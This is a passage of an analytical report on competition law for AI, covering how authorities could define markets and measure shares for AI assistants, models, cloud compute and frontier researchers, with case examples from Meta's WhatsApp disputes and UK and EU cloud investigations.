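American judges have relied more on what users do. The FTC claimed that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The case depended on whether TikTok and YouTube, which are free, were in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, which are also free. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta competed with both and did not have a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

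Boasberg considered an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta, who paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked what they did instead. The judge also considered the worldwide failure of Meta's apps in October 2021, India's ban on TikTok in 2020 and TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States in January 2025. When Meta's apps were unavailable, people turned heavily to TikTok and YouTube, and when TikTok was unavailable, they turned to Meta's apps.

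This evidence is good for showing where people go but poor for showing how many would leave after a small change. An outage is a total loss of quality, and someone who watches videos while Facebook is down might never leave Facebook over a few more advertisements. List's payments are closer to the price test, because someone offered money to stay away loses it by logging in. An authority could pay chatbot users in the same way, and could demand rivals' traffic records for the hours when ChatGPT was down. Outages may be a worse guide for chatbots than for social media, because people often use a chatbot to finish a particular piece of work and might wait for it to return.

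### The market for AI assistants in the WhatsApp cases

Two authorities have described a market for AI assistants, both in cases about Meta. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main product is an AI chatbot from the interface through which businesses reach WhatsApp users. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke were already using it. Meta gave them until 15 January 2026 to leave, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp.

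The Italian investigation had begun three months earlier, over Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp. In its opening decision, the Italian Competition Authority identified separate markets for messaging apps and for AI services that answer general questions, because they meet different needs and run on different technology. It put free and paid chatbots in the same market, noting that Meta AI was free while ChatGPT had both free and paid versions, and said the exact definition of the AI market could stay open for now.

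The Italian Competition Authority (2025) ordered temporary measures against Meta on 22 December 2025. It described the market as covering chatbots and assistants that answer varied questions and help with tasks such as sending reminders and managing a diary, and it expects them to develop into agents that carry out tasks for users. Most suppliers offer the same product across many countries, which suggests a wide geographic market. But a chatbot has to handle each country's language and culture, which might justify a narrower market.

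The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. That June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. Its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), refers to a "growing market for general-purpose AI assistants" but gives no market shares. Meta has said it will challenge the order in court, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*.

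Both authorities could leave the assistant market vague because they accuse Meta of dominating messaging, where the Italian authority put Meta's share at 60 to 70 percent. AI assistants are only the neighbouring market that Meta might distort. The Italian authority relied on a February 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that, where a neighbouring market is still developing, it is enough to identify a potential market. The judgment would not help an authority that accused frontier developers of dominating AI assistants together, because that authority would need the market's boundaries to calculate their shares.

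The Italian file contains some evidence on switching. In 2024 the company behind Luzia tried to move its users from WhatsApp to its own app and lost 50 to 60 percent of its monthly users. OpenAI told the authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that few of them downloaded the app when OpenAI urged them to. Both companies wanted the authority to act against Meta, so they had reason to stress how hard it is to move users. Taken at face value, their evidence suggests that a chatbot inside a messaging app is not a close substitute for the same chatbot outside it. That would support defining the market more narrowly than the authority did.

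Meta argued instead that switching between chatbots costs users little or nothing and that people use several. Zuckerberg had told investors that he expected people to use different assistants for different purposes but doubted they would use several for the same purpose. If he is right, work and entertainment assistants could be in separate markets even if the same model powers both.

Todd Davies, a competition law researcher who formerly worked at Google, argues in *Innovation or Infringement* (2025) that AI assistants are broad enough to compete in several markets at once, for instance with proofreading software and news sites. He also says that paid versions, which have higher usage limits and more powerful features, prove that people want assistants as a product in their own right. An authority might use the prices of these versions to roughly estimate the value of a higher limit, but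 companies bundle higher limits with stronger models, so the price of the limit alone is unknown.

### What to count when there is no revenue

Revenue is a misleading measure of market share when some products are free. The European Commission's notice allows other measures, including active users, time spent and the number of interactions. For AI, tokens are another option. The choice of measure can change which company appears to lead. For example, if assistant X answers two short questions a day from each of 900 people, and assistant Y completes ten long tasks a day for each of 100 programmers, X has more users and interactions, but Y may process more tokens.

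| Unit, per day | X | Y | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Minutes of attention | 4,500 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Messages | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% |
| Tokens | 900,000 | 20,000,000 | 4% |

Counting users favours companies that can add an assistant to products people already use, as Meta did with WhatsApp and Google can do with Android and its search engine. In a monthly total, someone who tapped the icon once counts as much as someone who works with the assistant all day. The number of users also depends on the period measured. On WhatsApp in Italy, ChatGPT had fewer than 500,000 daily users but between 500,000 and a million weekly ones.

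User totals also count some people more than once. The Italian authority's table for messaging apps adds up to more than 500 million monthly users in the EU, which has a little over 450 million people. The authority had only worldwide figures for most of WhatsApp's rivals, so it assumed that each had the same share of its users in the EU as WhatsApp. That is doubtful for an app like Line, whose users are mostly in Asia.

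For chatbots, the authority's opening decision used a survey of 1,300 American adults, in which 31 percent had used Meta AI in the past year and 31 percent had used ChatGPT. The authority called these figures shares, but they measure how many people have tried each product, so they can add up to more than 100 percent.

Time spent is a good measure of market share for products funded by advertising, because advertisers pay for attention. It understates the use of an assistant that answers quickly, or one that works alone for an hour on a task the user described in a minute. In its complaint against Meta, the FTC put the company's share of personal social networking above 80 percent by time spent and at 65 percent or more by monthly users.

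Message counts measure how often people use a product, but they give more weight to casual chat. They can also differ widely from user counts. According to figures the Italian authority collected, WhatsApp carries about 150 billion messages a day worldwide, roughly six times Facebook Messenger's 24 billion, but has only about twice as many monthly users in the EU.

Tokens come closest to measuring output because they track the work a model does and the chips it occupies. But counting tokens favours long-winded models and developers whose customers write software. If a developer releases a version that reasons at three times the length before answering, its token share rises even though it serves the same people. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can produce a different count at each company.

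An authority should calculate shares in several units and check whether the firms it suspects lead in all of them. If they lead only in tokens, or only in monthly users, it should be able to explain why that unit reflects their power over customers. Even consistent shares are only a starting point. The European Commission has warned that shares mean less where products differ greatly, because a firm with a small share may then have considerable power over the customers who particularly want its product.

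### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's parameters usually earns no licence revenue from them. Cloud companies run the model and charge for access, and other companies run it on their own machines, where outsiders cannot see how much they use it. The developer's market share by revenue may therefore be near zero even when its model accounts for a large part of usage.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models sell at a steep discount, which widens the gap between market shares measured by tokens and by revenue. Suppose open-weight and closed models each process half of all tokens, at 10 cents and $1 per million. Closed models then have 50 percent of the market by tokens and 91 percent by revenue, so an authority could use the same records to find that the leading closed developers have a modest combined share or an overwhelming one. Download counts don't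 solve the problem, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test may download it every night.

A firm can be dominant with a product it gives away, as Google was with Android. The Commission counted devices and found that Google had more than 95 percent of the market, outside China, for smartphone operating systems that phone makers can license. But Google kept control after giving Android away, because phone makers who wanted its app store had to accept its conditions, and the case was about those conditions. An open-weight developer generally has much less control over its users. It cannot raise the price of a file that other companies already have, or make the file worse, so the quality-decrease test does not apply. If the developer's next version is disappointing, customers can keep using the old one.

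How much control a developer keeps over an open model depends on the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission to use them, which kept out its largest rivals. Developers can also stop publishing new versions, and users who need the latest capability would then have to go elsewhere.

It seems sensible to count all use of open-weight models when calculating the size of the market, because customers of closed models could switch to them. Adding that use to the developer's own share is harder to justify unless the licence or a dependence on future versions gives the developer some power over it. This affects combined shares because some frontier developers release both open and closed models. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 alongside its closed ones, and Google publishes the open-weight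 Gemma models. If the authority counts every token that other firms generate with these models towards the developers' shares, their combined share rises even though they have not gained any customers they could exploit.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer's strongest model may have no customers. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved enough of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems to earn a gold medal, and said it would not release a model of that ability for many months. Sometimes a partner gets a model first. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Such models do not appear in public price lists, and their sales may be zero or hidden inside a larger agreement between the developer and its partner.

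Competition law has long had to deal with firms that consume their own output. The classic case concerned Alcoa, an American company that made aluminium ingot and turned much of it into sheet and other goods. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand considered three ways of calculating its share. The share was about 33 percent if he left out the ingot Alcoa used itself and counted recycled metal as competition, about 64 percent if he included that ingot, and more than 90 percent if he also left out recycled metal. Hand thought 33 percent was certainly not a monopoly and 90 percent was. He included the ingot Alcoa used because every sheet it rolled reduced the demand for ingot from other firms that rolled sheet.

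European practice is less favourable to this argument. The European Commission left in-house production out of market shares in its 2010 guidelines on agreements between suppliers and their buyers, although it accepted that such production could strengthen a firm's position. But in 2002 EU judges had overturned the Commission's ban on a merger between two French makers of electrical equipment, Schneider and Legrand, partly because officials had ignored components that competing manufacturers built into their own switchboards. Those switchboards competed with ones made by firms that bought the components, so leaving out the built-in components made the rivals look weaker than they were.

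Applied to AI, Hand's reasoning covers a developer that uses an unreleased model to build something it sells. If the model writes most of the code for the developer's own accounting software, the developer takes business from software companies that would have bought access to other models. Suppose three frontier developers sell 60 units of model use, all other developers sell 40, and the three use another 60 units themselves to make such products. Counting that internal use raises their combined share from 60 to 75 percent.

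The comparison works less well for a model that only helps its developer design the next one. Alcoa's ingot reached customers as sheet within weeks, but research may produce nothing to sell for a year, and it does not reduce anyone's demand for models in the meantime. Internal use also has no price, and a developer may generate billions of tokens in experiments and then discard them. Counting those tokens as sales would exaggerate its market share.

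Customers cannot switch to an unreleased model, so it does little to hold down the price of released ones. That is a good reason to exclude it from the market definition. It may still affect whether its owner has market power, because the owner could release it as soon as a rival began to catch up. US merger guidelines have treated firms that could enter a market quickly and cheaply as already taking part in it. A developer with a finished but unreleased model looks like such a firm, provided it has enough chips to serve customers and no safety problem that prevents release.

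Drug mergers offer a closer comparison than aluminium. The European Commission regularly considers medicines still in clinical trials, because a promising drug in late testing can threaten one already on sale. Officials can follow these drugs through public trial registers and roughly estimate their chance of success from the stage of testing. AI models in training have no comparable public register. The Commission can demand information from companies it investigates and fine them for misleading answers, but a customer or smaller competitor that wanted to complain would have to guess what the leading developers were holding back.

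## Measuring the combined share of models

AI developers do not publish comparable figures for sales or use, and the OECD describes data on their market shares as difficult to obtain. Researchers have relied on public information instead, including traffic on OpenRouter, lists of new models and news reports of business deals. Published HHIs for AI models range from about 360, equivalent to 28 equal firms, to 5,539, which is higher than two equal firms would produce.

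Du estimated each developer's share of the market for running models from early 2023 to early 2026. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated one HHI from OpenRouter's traffic and two more from a public database of model releases. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, counted business relationships that appear in public documents. Fideres, an economics consultancy, reported the combined use of the three leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

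| Source | Result | What it counts | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | HHI 4,558 in early 2023, 2,086 in early 2026; top four 81% | Developers' shares of model services | Proxies for market share | No sales volumes |
| Akimitsu | HHI 1,149 in July 2026; Chinese open-weight models 66% | Model use | OpenRouter | One small platform |
| Akimitsu | HHI about 490 in 2025 | Model releases, by developer | Release database | Ignores how much people use each model |
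| Akimitsu | HHI about 5,539 in 2026 | Model releases, by country | Release database | Countries are not firms; only 23 models |
| Cen and colleagues | HHI 0.036, or 360 on the usual scale | Business relationships involving models | Web pages found through Google | Ignores the size of deals |
| Fideres | Top three about 85% in 2025, 91% in 2026 | Chatbot use | A statistics website | "Use" has no clear definition |

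### Why the same three firms have 91 percent or 33

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious candidates for collective dominance, and the figures for their combined share conflict most. Their chatbots accounted for about 91 percent of chatbot use in 2026, according to Fideres. On OpenRouter, however, all American developers together had about 33 percent of traffic in July 2026, so these three had at most about a third.

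Part of the gap arises because Fideres was describing consumer chatbots, while OpenRouter serves software developers. Price explains another part, because the Chinese models are open-weight and sell at the steep discount that Demirer and colleagues found. If every American model on OpenRouter cost ten times as much per token as every Chinese one, the American developers' 33 percent of tokens would account for about 83 percent of spending.

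Neither figure is strong evidence. Fideres credits its numbers to a website called Command Linux and doesn't specify whether "use" means people, visits or messages. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the industry, and Akimitsu warns that its traffic is a snapshot, not a complete count.

The choice of data also affects which firms an authority would accuse. On OpenRouter, the largest developer had 19 percent of traffic in July 2026 and no other reached 16 percent, so the top three had less than 51 percent combined. Since Chinese models had two thirds of the traffic, the top three probably included at least one Chinese developer. An authority using chatbot figures would investigate three American companies with a very large combined share, while one using OpenRouter data might investigate a different group with a much smaller share.

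Akimitsu concludes that AI models are the least concentrated part of the industry and that public debate has focused on the wrong layer. The first claim depends heavily on the choice of data. OpenRouter's HHI of 1,149 is well below 1,800, the level at which US agencies now call a market highly concentrated, but Du's estimate of 2,086 is above it. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" only because the paper uses an older US threshold of 2,500.

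### Counting releases and deals

The HHI of about 490 comes from counting the 164 models that developers released in 2025. Each release has the same weight, so a model with no users counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT, and a developer that publishes a model in three sizes may count three times. The database labels all 164 as "frontier" models, far more than could have been at or near the highest capability in a single year. The figure is evidence that many organisations can train a large model, but not that customers would accept those models in place of the leading ones.

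Counting the same releases by country gives a much higher index, but the two published figures come from different years. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a country HHI of at least 4,040. The figure of 5,539 is for the first seven months of 2026, when the database recorded only 23 models. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce that figure. Moving one model from the first country to the second would cut the index to about 5,200.

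The country figure is of little use for identifying collective dominance, because competition law would not treat OpenAI and Meta as a group merely for being American. The figure could matter to a government worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

Cen and colleagues instead measured a company's "share" as its portion of all the business relationships in a network. To build the network, they searched Google month by month, from November 2022, for 36 model providers together with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition". A language model extracted the relationships described on each page. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand and confirmed 45, and they could no longer open the sources for most of the rest. The part of the network that concerns AI models contains 1,204 companies.

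This makes the HHI of 360 hard to compare with an ordinary one. Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI would have the same weight as a small licensing deal, and a partnership that appears in the news in five months counts five times. The 1,204 companies also include customers. Each deal seems to count for both sides, so a single developer that supplied every other company would have only half of the relationships, and the HHI would be about 2,500 instead of 10,000. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

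They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the most connected tenth of companies has gained a larger share of relationships since late 2023. But the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI has also risen, so the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies join a network, since the top tenth then contains more companies. The data are more useful to an authority for finding links between particular developers than for measuring their market power.

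### A falling HHI can hide a lasting group

Of these figures, Du's come closest to what an authority would want because they show developers' shares over time. The HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. Du infers that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust intervention has become less urgent. But most of the fall came early, with the index dropping by more than 1,300 points in the first year and only about 200 in the third.

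OpenAI's decline more than accounts for the fall in the index. Its share fell from 65 to 34 percent, which cut its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156, while the other developers' contribution rose from about 333 to 930. The four largest developers' combined share fell only from about 95 to 81 percent, because OpenAI's three closest rivals grew from a combined 30 percent to 47.

When a market moves from one dominant firm to several large ones, its HHI falls whether those firms compete hard or begin to act together. In 2023, an authority would have had reason to ask whether OpenAI was dominant alone. By 2026, OpenAI's share was below 40 percent, the level under which the European Commission generally considers single dominance unlikely, and an authority would have more reason to ask whether the large firms were collectively dominant.

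Even then, the published totals do not settle which firms belong to it. Du puts OpenAI at 34 percent, DeepSeek at 13 and the top four at 81. Two quite different markets fit these numbers and have an HHI of roughly 2,100:

| Invented market | Largest developers (%) | Rest of the market | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 34, 27, 13, 7 | Many tiny firms | 61% | 74% |
| One leader and four similar rivals | 34, 16, 16, 15, 13 | One firm with 6% | 50% | 66% |

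In the first market, a case would probably focus on the two leaders. In the second, it would be hard to explain why the group included the firms with 16, 16 and 15 percent but not DeepSeek, with 13 percent.

DeepSeek's rise from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months is the best evidence in these figures that an outsider can enter the market and gain share. But Du had no data on sales volumes and does not explain how the proxies produced each share, so it is unclear how much of that 13 percent came from paying customers.

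### Who took the lead

Market shares at one date cannot show how hard firms compete, so researchers also track how often the leader changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 standard tests into a capability score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had taken the lead since GPT-4, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

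In The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the finding, this becomes a lead that "changed hands 17 times". That is true of models but not of companies. Epoch's scores and release dates make it possible to work out which company led during the last two years of the period, when 13 of the 17 models reached the top:

| Period | Leading company | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
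| June to September 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| March to April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| April to November 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| November to December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| December 2025 to mid-June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 187 |

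The lead passed from one company to another only five times in two years. In seven other cases, OpenAI replaced its own leading model. OpenAI led for about 82 percent of the time, and no company outside the group of three led on any day.

Some of these lead changes were closer than the table suggests. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.9 and 155.6. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point over GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch regularly recalculates its scores, and a later version puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. If both comparisons had favored Anthropic, it would have taken the lead twice more, but still no fourth company would have led.

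Because the record leaves out unreleased models, it may also exaggerate how often one company's technology overtakes another's. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch counts models from their release. If the December version was as good as the released one, OpenAI already had a better model than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout the three weeks in which Google led.

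Customers do not necessarily switch to the leading model. Fideres argues that a business builds its working methods, custom tools and staff training around one model, which makes switching expensive even if a rival's model is slightly better. If that is right, Google could lead for three weeks without gaining many business customers. Fideres adds that AI could make switching cheaper by converting a company's tools from one developer's system to another's.

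Still, the contest for the lead is some evidence against collective dominance, because firms that keep trying to overtake one another are competing on quality, which is hard to reconcile with acting as one. It is much weaker evidence on whether outsiders could disrupt the group if the three firms began to compete less hard.

### Whether outsiders can enter

A few outsiders have come close to the top of Epoch AI's index. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the same score as OpenAI's o3, although OpenAI had released o3-pro a month earlier. xAI was then two years old, so a new company with enough money can apparently get near the frontier. It later fell back, and its Grok 4.3 scored 148.9 in April 2026, nine points below the leader. Meta's Muse Spark came closer that month, at about three points behind.

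Chinese developers have been further behind. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that American companies had made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

An outsider can limit the leaders' prices even if its models are weaker, because customers with easier work can switch to those models. The large share of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that models several months behind the best are good enough for many software developers.

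The OECD's AI Economic Frontier grew from two developers to eight. This is better evidence of outside pressure than the contest for the top score, because a smaller company can qualify with a cheap model. The eight include large technology companies and specialised AI firms from the United States and China, and developers usually stayed on the frontier for only a few months. But some of the eight may share no customers, since the frontier includes weak, inexpensive models as well as the strongest.

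The OECD's count of all language-model developers rose from nine to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, but this mainly measures how many companies have entered. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453 over the same period, so the average developer went from about two models to nearly ten. Neither count measures sales. If the 38 additional developers together had 5 percent of the market, the three largest could still have almost all the rest.

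Price changes may be more informative because they can show whether the leading firms react to an outsider. Du found that prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o for $5. The original GPT-4 had cost $30. Du attributes the change to international competition. But GPT-4o came out in the same month as DeepSeek's model, too soon for its price to have been much of a response. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released that July for $0.15, fits Du's explanation better.

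The statistical evidence for the break is also weaker than it looks. Du tested many possible dates and chose the one with the strongest result, which makes a chance result more likely to appear significant. The paper reports a 0.5 percent probability that the break arose by chance, but does not adjust that figure for the search. With the standard correction, the result would probably fall just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level.

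An authority could test outside pressure more directly by requiring the developers to hand over their sales records, then counting how many customers who left one of the three largest firms went to the other two. Suppose 100 business customers left OpenAI in a year, with 90 going to Anthropic or Google and ten to DeepSeek. OpenAI's share would fall, and the ranking might change, but the group would have lost only ten customers. If 60 had gone to DeepSeek instead, OpenAI's share would fall by the same amount, but the larger loss to DeepSeek would be evidence that the three could not raise prices together without losing business to outsiders.

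## Measuring shares of compute and talent

An outsider can win customers from the leading developers only if it has the chips to serve them and researchers who can keep its models competitive. Competition authorities therefore have reason to ask who holds these two inputs. Shares of both are hard to measure because several companies can have a claim on the same chip and nobody has settled which researchers belong in the market.

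### What a share of compute can measure

An authority could measure shares of compute by the chips each maker sells, the chips each company owns, the revenue from renting chips out, the electrical capacity of data centres, or the compute each buyer has under contract.

Chip sales measure the position of chip makers. The OECD's figure of 90 percent for Nvidia in 2023 covers only graphics processors. Epoch AI's estimate, which covers the computing power of all AI chips, put Nvidia's share at a little over 60 percent around the start of 2026. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, made much of the rest. Leaving those chips out raises the same problem as leaving out the ingot that Alcoa used itself. Google rents its chips to outside developers, including Anthropic, who might otherwise rent Nvidia's, so counting only the chips that makers sell overstates Nvidia's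 market power.

Ownership figures count the chips that companies have accumulated over several years. Epoch AI estimates that a few large cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI computing power, with Google owning the most, mainly because of the chips it designs. But some of the chips counted may be old, and others may be in storage until a data centre has the power to run them.

Cloud revenue is easier to find because companies publish some of it, but it mixes AI with ordinary web hosting and storage, and it omits chips that a company keeps for itself. Meta has bought vast numbers of AI chips but rented out almost none, so cloud revenue would barely reflect its compute. Outsiders can estimate power capacity from building permits and satellite images, but new chips do far more computation per megawatt than old ones. Contracts indicate who will have compute in future. OpenAI's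 2025 agreement with Oracle, for example, was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, but a developer that runs short of money may never use all it has ordered.

Regulators can identify different companies depending on whether they measure the compute each company owns or the compute it uses. Suppose the world has 200 units of compute. Cloud firm C owns 100, rents 60 of them to laboratory L and trains its own models on the other 40. Company D owns the remaining 100 and uses them all.

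| Measure | C | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units owned | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Units used | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Rental revenue | 100% | 0% | 0% |

C and L together have 100 of the world's 200 units of compute, or 50 percent, because L's 60 units are among C's 100. An authority assessing them together might add the 60 to the 100 and get 80 percent. If it did the same for everyone, it would count 260 units when only 200 exist.

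Real supply chains can be longer. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, which in turn supplied computing power to OpenAI. All three could include the same chip in their totals.

The right measure depends on the suspected harm. If the authority fears that C will refuse to rent chips to L's rivals, it should look at ownership and rental. If it fears that too few laboratories can train a frontier model, use is the better measure. Contract length also matters. If L's contract ends next month, C can soon give the 60 units to someone else, but with four years left, L's position is close to ownership. If C controlled L, the two would be one undertaking and the authority would count their units once. Cloud firms more often hold minority stakes in laboratories, where control is harder to establish.

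### The combined share of the three largest cloud firms

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the three largest cloud businesses. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a November 2026 news report, puts their shares of the world market in the first quarter of that year at 28, 21 and 14 percent. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS at 30 percent and Azure at 25 percent in Europe, citing the European Commission.

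The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) measured shares of cloud services for the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA) together and published them as ranges to protect companies' confidential data. Its final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), separates infrastructure services, which provide raw processing, storage and networking, from platform services, which provide tools for building and running applications on that infrastructure.

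| Market | Period | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, worldwide | Early 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Cloud, Europe | 2026 | 30% | 25% | Not given | At least 55% |
| Infrastructure, UK and EEA | 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 65–90% |
| Platforms, UK and EEA | 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 35–60% |

The same three firms' combined share therefore ranges from about a third to nine tenths of the market, depending on which region and services are counted. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,410 for cloud services, well below the US threshold of 1,800, and the worldwide shares in the table give almost the same number. But for infrastructure services in the UK and the EEA, even the lowest shares in the CMA's ranges give an HHI of 1,825 before counting any other company.

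Akimitsu found much higher concentration among chip industry suppliers. One firm does nearly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, for an index of about 8,100. Three firms make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, for an index of 4,174. Collective dominance seems a more natural question for the three memory makers than for the packaging firm, which an authority could examine for single-firm dominance.

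The European Commission regularly fines foreign companies, and in 2010 it fined a group of mostly Asian memory makers for fixing prices. Akimitsu therefore goes too far in arguing that antitrust cannot reach these suppliers because they are in foreign or state hands. The argument is more convincing for the minerals that China refines, since a competition authority has little power over another government's industrial policy.

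### The UK investigation of AWS and Microsoft

The UK case began with the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to its *Cloud services market study annexes*, Ofcom bought estimates from two market research firms, Synergy and IDC, and used them to identify 11 companies that seemed to account for much of the market. It then required those companies to provide their annual UK revenue from 2019 to 2022, broken down by service. These figures are a better basis for market shares than the analysts' estimates alone because they came from the companies' own records. But Ofcom allocated revenue to the UK by billing, which could distort shares in AI, where a few laboratories spend so much that one customer's billing address could move a large part of the market's revenue into or out of the UK.

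Ofcom referred the cloud services market to the CMA in October 2023. The CMA's provisional decision in January 2025 put processing, storage and networking in one infrastructure market. Customers cannot use storage in place of processing, but every infrastructure provider supplied all three, and the CMA had no evidence that competition differed between the three services.

The CMA provisionally excluded infrastructure that runs on AI chips, which it calls accelerated compute, and kept it separate from ordinary cloud services in its final decision of 31 July 2025. It found that customers could not substitute ordinary servers for these chips, and that only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, rented them. It concluded that the supply of AI chips did not yet have much effect on competition in ordinary cloud services.

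The CMA's infrastructure shares do not measure the compute that frontier developers rent. The CMA described Microsoft, AWS and Google as strong suppliers of AI chips through the cloud and their competitors as significantly weaker, but an authority investigating AI compute would still need separate figures that include specialists such as CoreWeave.

In the markets it defined, the CMA found that competition was not working well. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. They faced egress fees for moving their data out and technical differences that made one company's services hard to replace with another's. Data centres are expensive to build, and a company that leaves the business recovers little of the money. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above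 the level in a well-functioning market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. It did not estimate the actual overcharge.

The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS each had significant market power. It did not find that they acted together, and it did not need to, because the test in a UK market investigation is whether features of a market harm competition. Some of its evidence makes it hard to describe Microsoft as acting jointly with its rivals. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charged certain customers of its own cloud, which raised AWS's and Google's costs and weakened their offers to customers who needed that software.

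The CMA inquiry group recommended that the authority's board prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to set rules for each company. On 31 March 2026 the board decided not to begin those investigations, which the law firm Macfarlanes described as a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around use*. Amazon and Microsoft instead made commitments on egress fees and on making their services work with those of rivals. These commitments are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The board planned to review progress after six months.

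In October 2026 the CMA concluded that further action could improve customers' choice (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it began gathering evidence on two technologies that can affect a move between clouds: the software that controls who may use a system, and Kubernetes, which manages applications across many machines. It had opened a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software in May, and on 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The UK process has therefore come close to regulating Microsoft, one of the two firms, for its software rather than its share of the cloud.

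### The EU's investigations of the same two firms

The European Commission opened three cases on 18 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large digital platforms it calls gatekeepers. According to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), two of the cases examined whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers although neither met the law's thresholds for size, users and market position. The third examined whether the law's existing duties suit cloud services.

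On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that their cloud services should be gatekeepers. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their turnover, investment, capacity and leading position over many years, as well as the difficulty customers have in switching, but gives no market share for either.

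In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud provider, though it expected this to change. Less than a year later, the European Commission considered that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in that choice. It added that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand AI created. The market may have changed that quickly, but the two authorities also asked different customers different questions, and the European announcement gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

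At the end of November 2026, the European Commission had not made a final decision, but CNA reported that one was due within weeks. If the decision confirms the preliminary view, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google Cloud's growth. An authority that accused the two leaders of collective dominance could expect the same complaint.

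### Defining a market for frontier researchers

When companies compete for researchers, the companies are the buyers, so the hypothetical monopolist test works in reverse. The authority asks whether a single company that employed every frontier researcher could profitably cut their pay by a small, lasting amount, such as 5 percent. The 2023 US merger guidelines allow this version.

The critical loss formula still applies if t is the pay cut and g, which replaces the profit margin, is the gap between a researcher's value to the employer and that researcher's pay, both as fractions of the original pay:

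L = t / (t + g)

Suppose each of 100 researchers earns $2 million a year and is worth $3 million to the employer, so g is 0.5. After a 5 percent pay cut, the employer gains $1.1 million instead of $1 million from each researcher who stays. Its total gain rises slightly if nine researchers leave and falls if ten do.

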